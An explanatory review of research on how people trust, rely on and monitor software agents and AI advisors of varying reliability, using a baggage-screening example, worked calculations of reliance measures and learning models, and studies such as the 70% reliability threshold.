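# How people trust and monitor software agents of varying reliability, and how confidence signals change their reliance

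## What trust, reliance and monitoring mean, and how they are measured

A software agent is a program that gives advice, raises alarms or carries out tasks for a person. The term covers both a simple cockpit warning system and a language model that writes code. Agents are sometimes wrong, so the operator (the person who uses the agent, supervises it or is responsible for it) has to judge how good it is and decide when to follow it and how often to check it. Psychologists and engineers have studied these judgements since the 1980s, at first mostly with industrial controllers, autopilots and alarms, and more recently with AI.

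Suppose an airport baggage screener uses a program that puts a red frame around X-ray images of bags it classifies as dangerous. The program is right about 80 of every 100 bags, so its reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, is 80%. That figure holds only for a stated task and period, and a new scanner or a holiday season full of wrapped presents could change it. A confidence signal is anything by which an agent shows how likely it is to be right in a particular case. This program doesn't give one, so a hair dryer flagged by mistake gets the same red frame as a pistol, and nothing on the screen shows which bags the program got wrong.

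The screener's trust is her attitude that the program will help her in an uncertain situation. Her reliance is her behaviour in following the red frames or leaving the job to them. Monitoring is checking the program against other information, for instance by opening the bag or studying the raw image. How much she trusts the program may not match how much she relies on it or monitors it. When the queue is long, she may follow every frame despite having little trust in the program, because she has no time for anything else. A colleague who trusts it highly may still open every framed bag because the airport's rules require it. A veteran may trust the program but often overrule it because she trusts her own eyes more.

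Trust calibration is how closely the operator's trust matches the agent's actual reliability. Over-reliance is following the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. These are errors of behaviour, and an operator with well-calibrated trust can still make either one. If a program is right 80% of the time and a screener believes this, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she still doesn't know which 20 bags in every 100 it gets wrong. To identify them she needs discrimination, the ability to tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones.

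### Where the concepts come from

In the 1980s, Bonnie Muir drew on research about couples, in which trust starts from a partner's predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. She proposed that an operator's trust in a machine grows through the same stages. She and Neville Moray tested her model on a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people could control the process by hand or leave it to the automation. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports that the operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less.

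Parasuraman and Riley (1997) focused on behaviour and gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined use as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must work with the result.

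*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with real cases of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits. Lee and See wanted to explain both with one account of trust, and the field still uses their definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Because the definition includes vulnerability, someone who stands to lose nothing if the agent fails does not have to trust it.

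Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or risky behaviour itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can also affect reliance, such as workload, the operator's self-confidence, or the effort of switching the automation on. Lee and See therefore concluded that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

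They also named three bases of trust. Performance is what the agent does, including its record of judging bags correctly. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. A screener might trust the program because it has caught every pistol this month, because an engineer has explained how it recognises metal, or because the manufacturer designed it for exactly this airport's scanners. The distinction helps explain a result of Muir and Moray's, whose data suggested the reverse of the predicted order, with faith first and predictability last. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* later re-examined the pasteuriser task because of this result. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it work, so they had grounds for trusting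 its purpose before they had any evidence of its performance.

Besides calibration, Lee and See use resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits an agent. Suppose the airport runs the program on three lanes, where it is right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a screener estimates 78%, 80% and 82%. Her estimates are nearly right on average, but they vary much less than the program's actual reliability, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust tracks differences between parts of the agent and changes over time. A screener with high functional specificity trusts the program on pistols and doubts it on ceramic knives. One with high temporal specificity trusts it less on the afternoon when the scanner produces dim images, then more again after the repair. More specific trust brings a screener closer to knowing which individual answers to doubt.

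### What a trust rating leaves out

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites a count of more than 30 measures, including heart rate and skin conductance, but the most cited is a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for users of generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which is not the same as actually relying on it.

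Patton collected 25 published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used or followed the automation. They ranged from −.23 to .71, with an average of .15. A correlation of .15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Muir and Moray reported a strong link, but Patton's table gives two correlations for their work, .71 and −.16, each from six people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average, and concluded that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. In the studies they reviewed, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when experimenters raised an agent's reliability. So ratings and behaviour can both respond to the agent and still be poor substitutes for each other. Many researchers have inferred trust from behaviour, but there is only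 weak support for doing that or for predicting behaviour from a rating.

Most studies also hand out the questionnaire only once, at the end, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), although trust can strengthen or decay from one interaction to the next. Ratings are also hard to compare with reliability. If the screener circles 5 on a seven-point scale, nobody can tell whether that is too much trust for a program that is right 80% of the time. An experimenter can ask her for a percentage instead, but her answer is then a belief about reliability and leaves out whatever else goes into her attitude. In a 2023 survey of attempts to improve trust calibration, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller found that the way studies measured calibration often limited what anyone could conclude about the attempts.

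### Agreement, switching and what they hide

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. In the standard experiment, a person answers first, then sees the agent's advice, then gives a final answer. The 75 participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* each did this 40 times in a memory test, choosing which of two images they had seen before. This design gives two measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the agent's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the agent's answer.

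A made-up example shows the trouble with both. Ruth and Tom each screen the same 100 bags, and each judges 70 correctly without help. The program judges 80 correctly. If its errors are independent of theirs, each screener and the program are both right on 56 bags and both wrong on 6, while only the program is right on 24 and only the screener on 14. That leaves 38 disagreements. Ruth switches to the program's answer on 19 of these, and the program is right on all 19. Tom also switches on 19, but they include all 14 bags where he was right and only 5 of the 24 where the program was right.

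| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 81% | 81% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the program was right | 19 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Right first answers kept when the program was wrong | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Final accuracy | 89% | 61% |

Ruth and Tom have identical agreement and switching scores, yet Ruth gained 19 points from the program and Tom lost 9. Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was correct, which is the main criticism in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight of the 22 reported agreement fractions and eight reported switch fractions. Final accuracy, which 16 reported, distinguishes Ruth from Tom, but not from a screener who ignores the program and is right 89% of the time on her own.

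A measure of reliance that ignores whether advice is correct can be used even when no one knows the correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a conversational assistant argued that the budget in an expert's recommendation was too high, and the experimenters counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice, though no one could say what the right budget was. Such a study can show how much an assistant sways people, but not whether they were wise to change their minds.

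When the correct answers are available, the measures in the third and fourth rows of the table come closest to what an employer would want to know. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023 as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and about half of the studies in the review use them. Both measures count only cases where the operator and the agent initially disagree, so they exclude cases where both make the same mistake.

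Older practice does register it, but only by counting every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, whether or not the advice changed the answer. By that rule, Ruth over-relied on 6 of the 20 bags that the program got wrong, because she had already made the same errors herself. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only cases where the person gave up a right first answer, and by that formula she never over-relied. Two papers can therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour, so a reader has to check which rule each one used.

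The findings apply less widely than the number of studies suggests. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, about half of the papers report that the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise or stakes, and seven simulated the AI. Lee and See hold that trust involves vulnerability, so it is unclear how much trust these experiments involved. The measures also assume that advice is either right or wrong and that a person can accept or reject it. Someone who hands a whole programming job to an agent has no initial answer to change, and the result may be partly right.

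### Measuring monitoring

Researchers usually measure monitoring by tracking where people look, or by counting how often they call up the underlying data. Some then treat the result as an index of trust, on the assumption that people watch what they distrust. That assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Patton's average correlation between trust and monitoring is −.31, but it rests on three correlations, one of them from six people. The average falls to −.14 when it includes a study in which participants had to ask for extra information before deciding. Patton attributes the difference to effort, since a glance takes almost none, while requesting, reading and interpreting information takes a good deal. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, pooled three experiments and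 found that people looked at the automation less often the more they trusted its performance. They found no such relation for trust in its process or purpose. A questionnaire that combines all three bases of trust into one score may therefore obscure the link between trust in performance and monitoring.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reliability of 80% also leaves open what kind of errors an agent makes. For an agent that raises alarms there are four possible outcomes. Suppose that 20 of 100 bags in a training session contain a weapon:

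| | Program marks the bag | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon in the bag (20) | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| No weapon (80) | 16 false alarms | 64 correct rejections |

The program is right on 80 bags (16 + 64). A useless program that never marked any bag would also be right on 80, with 20 misses and no false alarms.

The base rate, which is how often the danger occurs, matters as much as how well the program tells dangerous bags from safe ones. Weapons are far rarer on a real shift than in training. If 10 bags in 1,000 contain one and the program is exactly as good as before at telling the two kinds of bag apart, it produces 8 hits, 2 misses, 198 false alarms and 792 correct rejections. Its reliability is still 80%, but fewer than 4% of its alarms are true, compared with half in training. Parasuraman and Riley considered this a common cause of disuse, because designers set the trade-off between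 false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, and operators stop using a system whose alarms are mostly false.

Because alarm systems make different kinds of error, people can follow them in different ways. Patton, following Meyer, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is accepting that all is well while the alarm is silent. Patton uses "dependence" for both together. A screener can be high in compliance and low in reliance if she opens every marked bag but still searches the unmarked ones herself.

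## How people learn how reliable an agent is

The baggage screener has to learn from experience how often her program is right. Each bag she opens shows only whether the program was right about that bag, and a short run of bags is weak evidence. A program with a reliability of 80% has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer of its next ten bags right, while a program with a reliability of 60% has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more. A longer record would give her a good estimate if the program's reliability never changed. But the scanner may start producing dim images, and then last month's results are a poor guide to the program's current reliability. If she averages over her whole record, she will notice the change late, but if she relies on the last few bags, she will mistake runs of bad luck for a change. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot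 Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that the way people observed changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the probabilities predicted.

She also has to find out whether the program was right, which is often harder. If she opens only the bags with a red frame, she sees every false alarm but no misses. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked repeatedly with an AI advisor and adjusted to the quality of its advice only when the experimenters gave them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

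Expertise can partly replace feedback. The participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, were mostly nurses. They gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than right ones before they learned which were wrong, presumably because some of the wrong ones looked implausible to them.

### Tracking a rate that shifts

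Three experiments at the University of Western Australia recorded, case by case, how people learn an agent's reliability. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported two of them, and a companion paper the same year reported the third. Altogether, 260 students used a set of rules to sort ships on a sea chart into six types. For each ship, students chose a type, rated their confidence, saw the agent's advice, accepted or rejected it, and then saw the correct answer. They then used a slider to estimate how likely the agent was to be right about the next ship. Most earlier studies had asked for this estimate only after a block of many cases, which hides the effect of a single error.

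The experimenters changed the agent's reliability without warning. In one experiment it was 90% for some students and 60% for others over the first 40 ships, then 75% for everyone over the next 80. In another it alternated every 40 ships between 95% and 55%, and stayed at 75% for a comparison group. In the last experiment it began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90%.

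The students' estimates of the agent's reliability moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on their estimates. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had experienced a period when the agent was unreliable still gave lower estimates after it became reliable again.

### Rival models of the learning

Several mental processes could produce a lagging estimate. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared seven of them in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* They excluded 20 students who seemed disengaged, then fitted a model of each process to every remaining student's series of estimates.

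The Bayesian model, also called beta-binomial, assumes that the agent has one fixed reliability and that the person counts successes and failures. If she starts with a flat prior, meaning that she considers every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, her estimate is

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Every case counts equally, however long ago it happened.

The delta rule needs no counting. The person keeps one running estimate and shifts it part of the way towards each new outcome:

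new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the screener has seen the program get 90 of 100 bags right, and it then gets one wrong. If she follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 and her estimate stood at 0.90, it falls nine points, to 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81. If she is a Bayesian who began with a flat prior, it falls less than one point, from 91/102 (0.892) to 91/103 (0.883). Under the delta rule, each new case reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, so most of the hundred bags now barely affect her estimate. Psychologists call this greater influence of the latest outcomes a recency effect.

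Whether the effect is a fault depends on how stable the agent's reliability is. If the program's reliability drops to 50%, then after 20 more bags the delta rule brings her estimate down to about 0.55 on average, while the Bayesian estimate is still about 0.83. If the reliability stays at 90%, the delta-rule estimate keeps fluctuating, typically by about seven percentage points in either direction, even though the program hasn't changed.

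In the two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps two running estimates of the agent's reliability, one with a low learning rate and one with a high one. Normally she goes by the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than a threshold, she infers that the agent has changed and goes by the fast one. For students who started with the 90% agent in the first experiment, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. With those values and a starting estimate of 0.90, one error lowers the slow estimate to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The gap is just under the threshold, so she reports 0.87. A second error in a row pushes the gap over the threshold, and her reported estimate drops to 0.38. One success then brings it back to 0.85.

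| Estimate | Start | After one error | After a second error | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 90 of 100 right so far | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.756 |
| Two-kernel delta rule | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.380 | 0.851 |

The "if it ain't broke" model, which Gallistel and colleagues proposed in 2014, assumes that people keep their estimate of an agent's reliability until they have enough evidence that the estimate is wrong. They then decide whether the agent changed at some point. If they think it did, they make a new estimate using only what happened after that point. They can also later decide that a change they had inferred did not happen. Under this model, estimates stay the same for long periods and then jump.

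In memory-sampling models, people rely on recalled cases instead of keeping a running estimate. In one version, the person answers from a single past case, and recent cases are more likely to be recalled. In another, she uses either the latest case or the average of all of them. In contingent sampling, she recalls earlier times when the last few outcomes followed the same pattern as the latest ones, such as a success and then an error, and goes by what happened next.

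Strickland and colleagues scored the models with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-kernel rule ranked first in seven of the eight experimental conditions and second in the other, because of one student with very unusual answers. The simple delta rule also did fairly well, but with only one learning rate it could not match both the sharp reaction to the latest outcome and the slow drift over many cases.

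The results are less clear for individual students, because different models fit different students best. For 83% of the students, one model fit clearly better than the rest. Among those students, the two-kernel rule, the best model overall, fit best for 17% to 48%, depending on the condition. "If it ain't broke" fit best for up to 37%, and the Bayesian model for no more than 9%. A baseline with no learning fit best for 47% in the condition where reliability dipped only from 90% to 70%. Some of those students may not have noticed the dip, and others may not have been trying.

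In this task, the students reacted to the latest outcome in the wrong direction. The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block of eight or ten ships, so an error made another error slightly less likely on the next ship. The students should have raised their estimates a little after an error, but they lowered them. Contingent sampling fitted badly because someone who had learned from what usually follows an error would not have lowered her estimate. Outside the laboratory, a fault or a change in the weather can cause several errors in a row, so reacting as the students did would often help.

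The design may also have favoured some models. The slider went back to 50% before every answer, so students had to move it each time. In Gallistel's experiments the slider stayed at the person's last answer, which made it easier to leave alone and may explain the steps he saw. The students also had only one job, received feedback on every case and saw at most 160 ships. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experienced operators may behave more like the "if it ain't broke" model, and that busy operators may stop updating their estimates for a while.

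### When trust ratings stay put

Researchers at Dalhousie University changed an agent's reliability in small steps and asked people about trust rather than probability. People judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, after an agent recommended an answer. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the agent's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Every ten pictures, people rated how strongly they agreed that they could trust the system.

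Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found that trust declined both in the group whose agent became less reliable and in the group whose agent improved. In a second experiment, the agent started at 70% reliability instead of 50%, and trust rose. They concluded that trust recovers poorly after people have used an unreliable agent, and that people should start using an agent only when it is reliable enough.

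In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people answer before seeing the recommendation to measure the switch fraction. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) also showed people the correct answer after every picture.

| | Correct answers shown | Trust ratings | Accuracy with the agent's help |
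|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, from 50% or 100% | No | Fell in both groups | Followed reliability |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Flat, the same in both groups | Followed reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Flat, higher in the group that began at 100% | Followed reliability |

People's final accuracy rose with the agent's reliability in all three studies, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a more reliable agent gives better advice even to people who have learned nothing about it. For example, suppose a person is right about 70% of the pictures on her own and switches to the agent's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever its record. If her errors and the agent's are independent, her final accuracy is 60% with an agent that is right half the time and 85% with one that is always right.

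Switching is a better test, and only Holland and colleagues measured it. It rose by about two percentage points per block in the group whose agent improved and fell by about three in the group whose agent got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was. A 50-point change in reliability therefore shifted switching by perhaps 10 to 15 points.

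Even that shift could happen without people noticing that the agent changed. Without feedback, a person's main clue to the agent's reliability is how often it agrees with her, which is a poor guide. If she is right 70% of the time, agreement rises only from 50% to 70% as the agent goes from guessing to perfect, and she can't tell which of the remaining disagreements are her own mistakes. But a better agent disagrees with her mostly on pictures she got wrong. Those are probably the ones she felt least sure about, so if she tends to give way when unsure, she will switch to the agent's answer more often even though her general opinion of it hasn't changed.

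In Holland and Neyedli's study, trust didn't follow reliability even after people saw the correct answers, which suggests that missing feedback isn't the whole explanation. They interpret this as complacency among people who had formed a good first impression, but they measured only trust, self-confidence and accuracy, none of which shows whether people had stopped checking.

The ship students also had feedback, and their estimates did change. One difference is that they used the slider to forecast the next case, while the Dalhousie statement measured an attitude, which can include a first impression or a general view of technology. The ship students also had to give a new estimate after every case, which probably made them pay closer attention to the agent's record than people who rated their trust every ten pictures.

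The studies also disagree about how much the starting level matters. It had a lasting effect on trust when people saw feedback, and Rittenberg and colleagues found that starting at 70% instead of 50% changed how trust developed. Holland and colleagues found no difference between their groups, and suspect that answering first changed how people saw the advice. Bad spells had a lasting effect in the ship experiments, which makes it more likely that early unreliability does some harm. But an agent that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, so the result may not carry over to an agent that starts out mediocre but useful.

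### First failures and easy failures

Many researchers have found that trust falls faster than it grows. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, people encountered automated vehicles whose external displays signalled their intentions. Their average trust rating was 4.75 at the start, rose to 5.32 after the display had worked without fault, and fell to 4.04 after some malfunctions. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* compared a robot that succeeded in all five rounds of a task with one that failed in all five. Trust in the successful robot rose significantly only between the first and second rounds, while trust in the failing one dropped between most rounds.

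People's estimates of an agent's reliability can fall more after an error than they rise after a success, even if people have no special sensitivity to failure. Someone who expects an agent to be right 90% of the time learns little from another success. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a success raises her estimate from 0.90 to 0.91, and an error lowers it to 0.81. The Bayesian's estimate in the earlier example also moves about eight times as far after an error as after a success. An experiment shows that people overreact to failures only if their estimates drop more than these models predict.

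One theory predicts such a drop. It holds that people expect machines to be flawless, a "perfect automation schema", so any error shocks them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers this as a reason why people often underestimate imperfect agents. But Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research contradicts the theory, and the ship experiments fit it poorly. In the two-kernel model, the students' average starting estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Even when the experimenters told students that the agent had been right 90% of the time, their average starting estimates were 0.77 to 0.84.

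Evidence is mixed on the common claim that the first failure damages trust most. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that a simulated classifier had labelled, either for military security or for social media moderation. The classifier either made no error or raised one false alarm, on the first image, on the last or at a random point. Timing affected trust, especially in the lower-stakes setting, and Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could improve people's impression of a system by making it end on a success. They also cite one robot study in which failures at the end reduced trust more, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

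The delta rule gives late failures more weight than early ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last of 14 outcomes has about four times the weight of the first. An early failure could still damage trust more in practice, because someone who gives up on an agent after its first mistake never sees its later successes. Most experiments can't detect this effect because they keep showing people the agent's answers. Nobody in the image study saw more than one error, so it can't show whether a first failure reduces trust more than a second. Trust in the failing robot kept falling as its failures mounted, which is evidence against the idea that the first failure does nearly all the damage.

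There is better evidence that trust falls when an agent fails at something the operator can easily do herself. Strickland and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson that found this effect. If the program misses a pistol in plain view, the screener may reasonably conclude that it can't find a hidden one. That reasoning works well for a human colleague, who has trouble with mostly the same bags as she does. But a program may miss an obvious pistol because of an odd reflection and still find hidden ones better than she can.

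Easy errors are also the ones she can spot without feedback. She notices when the program misses an obvious pistol, but if it misses a well-hidden one, she probably does too. She will then remember mostly easy failures, so she may think the program foolish and still overestimate its overall reliability.

People don't always penalize machines more than humans for obvious errors. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had people search a simulated office building with help from teammates they believed to be either human or robotic. After a teammate made an obvious error, people were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought the teammate was human.

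### Several agents, or one agent with uneven skill

In the same series of experiments, some people worked with two agents of different reliability. They could tell the better agent from the worse one and adjusted their trust and reliance accordingly, but each agent's reliability also biased their view of the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether they believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews later research that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

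Biswas and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which one agent does several jobs and does some of them badly. They told 240 people that a single AI would help them check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, which are stylised figures rather than measurements of any current model. Each task had ten cases, the order of the tasks varied, and people saw the correct answer after every case.

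People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If one person's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next, or about four in a simpler analysis. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for people's own estimates.

Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as irrational, because a rational person would start each unrelated task afresh. That standard is strict, since someone who sees a system garble simple sentences can sensibly wonder whether it can plan a trip. The carryover is an error only to the extent that the skills are unrelated. They were unrelated in this experiment, but an operator of a real assistant usually can't know in advance whether they are. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity,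 a separate level of trust for each thing the agent does.

Within each task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given their own stated expectations. This seems to contradict the ship students' strong reactions to single outcomes, but the number of cases may explain part of the difference. With a flat prior, a first error should lower a Bayesian's estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, while a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.45. After a hundred cases, the delta rule moves the estimate further than Bayes' rule does. A person with a constant learning rate would therefore react too little over the ten cases in each of these tasks and too much over a long shift.

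An agent's reliability can also vary within a single task. Carter, Loft and Visser (2024), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, gave students an agent that identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, so it was right on 48 of 96 images. Someone who noticed how weather affected it would know to follow it in clear weather and ignore it in fog, even though it would seem useless judged only by its overall reliability.

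Some of these patterns are easier to find than others. Strickland and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and others, which found that the performance of human-AI teams depended on how simple the rule behind the AI's errors was, and on whether the AI failed every time the rule applied or only sometimes. The agent in the ship-classification experiments made its errors at random, so the students could learn only its error rate. When an agent shows its confidence, the operator can also learn how often it is right at each level of confidence, and *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people do learn this with practice.

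## How reliability and the type of error turn into reliance

Once a screener has learned roughly how often her program is right, she can use a simple rule and follow it when it is more likely to be right than she is. Ruth and Tom, the screeners in the earlier example, were each right on 70% of bags, so always following their program would have raised their accuracy to 80%. If the program had been right on only 60% of bags, with errors still independent of theirs, they would have been right in about 61% of the disagreements and should have kept their own answers.

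The rule treats a missed weapon and a needless search as equally bad, but airports don't. It also works best when applied bag by bag, because a screener who is good at spotting pistols but poor at spotting ceramic knives may be more accurate if she overrules the program on pistols and follows it on knives. The rule implies that a bad program can't lower her accuracy, since she can always ignore it. In experiments, however, people rely on programs both more and less than the rule recommends, and bad programs sometimes make them less accurate.

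### Trust relative to self-confidence

The screener doesn't know either probability. She has only her trust in the program and her confidence in herself, and if either is too high or too low, she can make the wrong choice. If she is right on 70% of bags but believes she is right on 85%, she will overrule a program that she correctly believes is right on 80%.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant like Muir and Moray's, with three automatic controllers. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee fitted a time-series model, which lets the result of one trial depend on earlier ones. Trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with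 different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted.

These percentages are far above the 2% or so implied by Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance, partly because Lee followed the same operators over time and accounted for their self-confidence. But the model also included each operator's bias. A person who always prefers manual control is easy to predict whatever she thinks of the automation that day, so the 86.5% can't be attributed to trust alone.

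Operators also switched to manual control more readily than to automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. Perhaps a broken controller is easy to recognise, while an operator who is losing control by hand can always hope that the next adjustment will work.

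In other research on the pasteurisation plant, by contrast, operators turned to unreliable automation when they could no longer manage the plant themselves (reviewed in Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018, *Understanding Is Key*). So overload can lead people to rely on an agent, but it doesn't always.

Balfe and her colleagues also watched experienced railway signallers for 90 minutes each at four British signalling centres. The signallers used Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets the tracks for trains and decides which late train goes first. They could switch it off, but earlier research had found that signallers rarely did except during extreme disruption. More often they set a route before the system could, or disabled it on one section of track. Signallers who intervened more or less than others differed on some dimensions of trust. The strongest was how well they understood the system,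 rather than its reliability or competence. The researchers had expected dimensions other than these two to emerge, because a railway would not install a signalling system that was often wrong. When everyone uses the same very reliable agent, reliability can't explain much of the difference between them.

### Is an agent below 70% worse than none?

The best-known figure in this research comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who concluded that a decision aid less than about 70% reliable is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explained how Wickens and Dixon arrived at this figure and then tried to improve on their method.

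Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one, which gave 35 comparisons. The participants could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few scored 2 or −2 because the aid was significantly better or worse than another aid that had already scored 1 or −1. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability, and it crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

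This scoring has a weakness. Whether a difference is statistically significant depends partly on how many people took part, so a harmful aid can score 0 in a small study and a barely useful one can score 1 in a large study. Rein and colleagues used effect sizes instead, dividing the difference in average performance by the standard deviation. They rejected seven of the 16 studies, mostly for lack of a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three. Their 34 comparisons gave the line

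effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. That is close to the original figure, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data hardly pin the threshold down.

The evidence of harm is also narrow. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies by the same research group, both using simulated flying tasks that involved multitasking. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. By contrast, in one visual search experiment, an aid that was right 67% of the time helped a great deal.

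A further problem with a reliability threshold is that the same software's measured reliability can vary widely with how correct predictions are counted. Rein and colleagues met this problem when they tried to use their threshold to decide whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show on controllers' radar screens. Its reliability was above 72% when they gave it credit for a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below 39% when they didn't.

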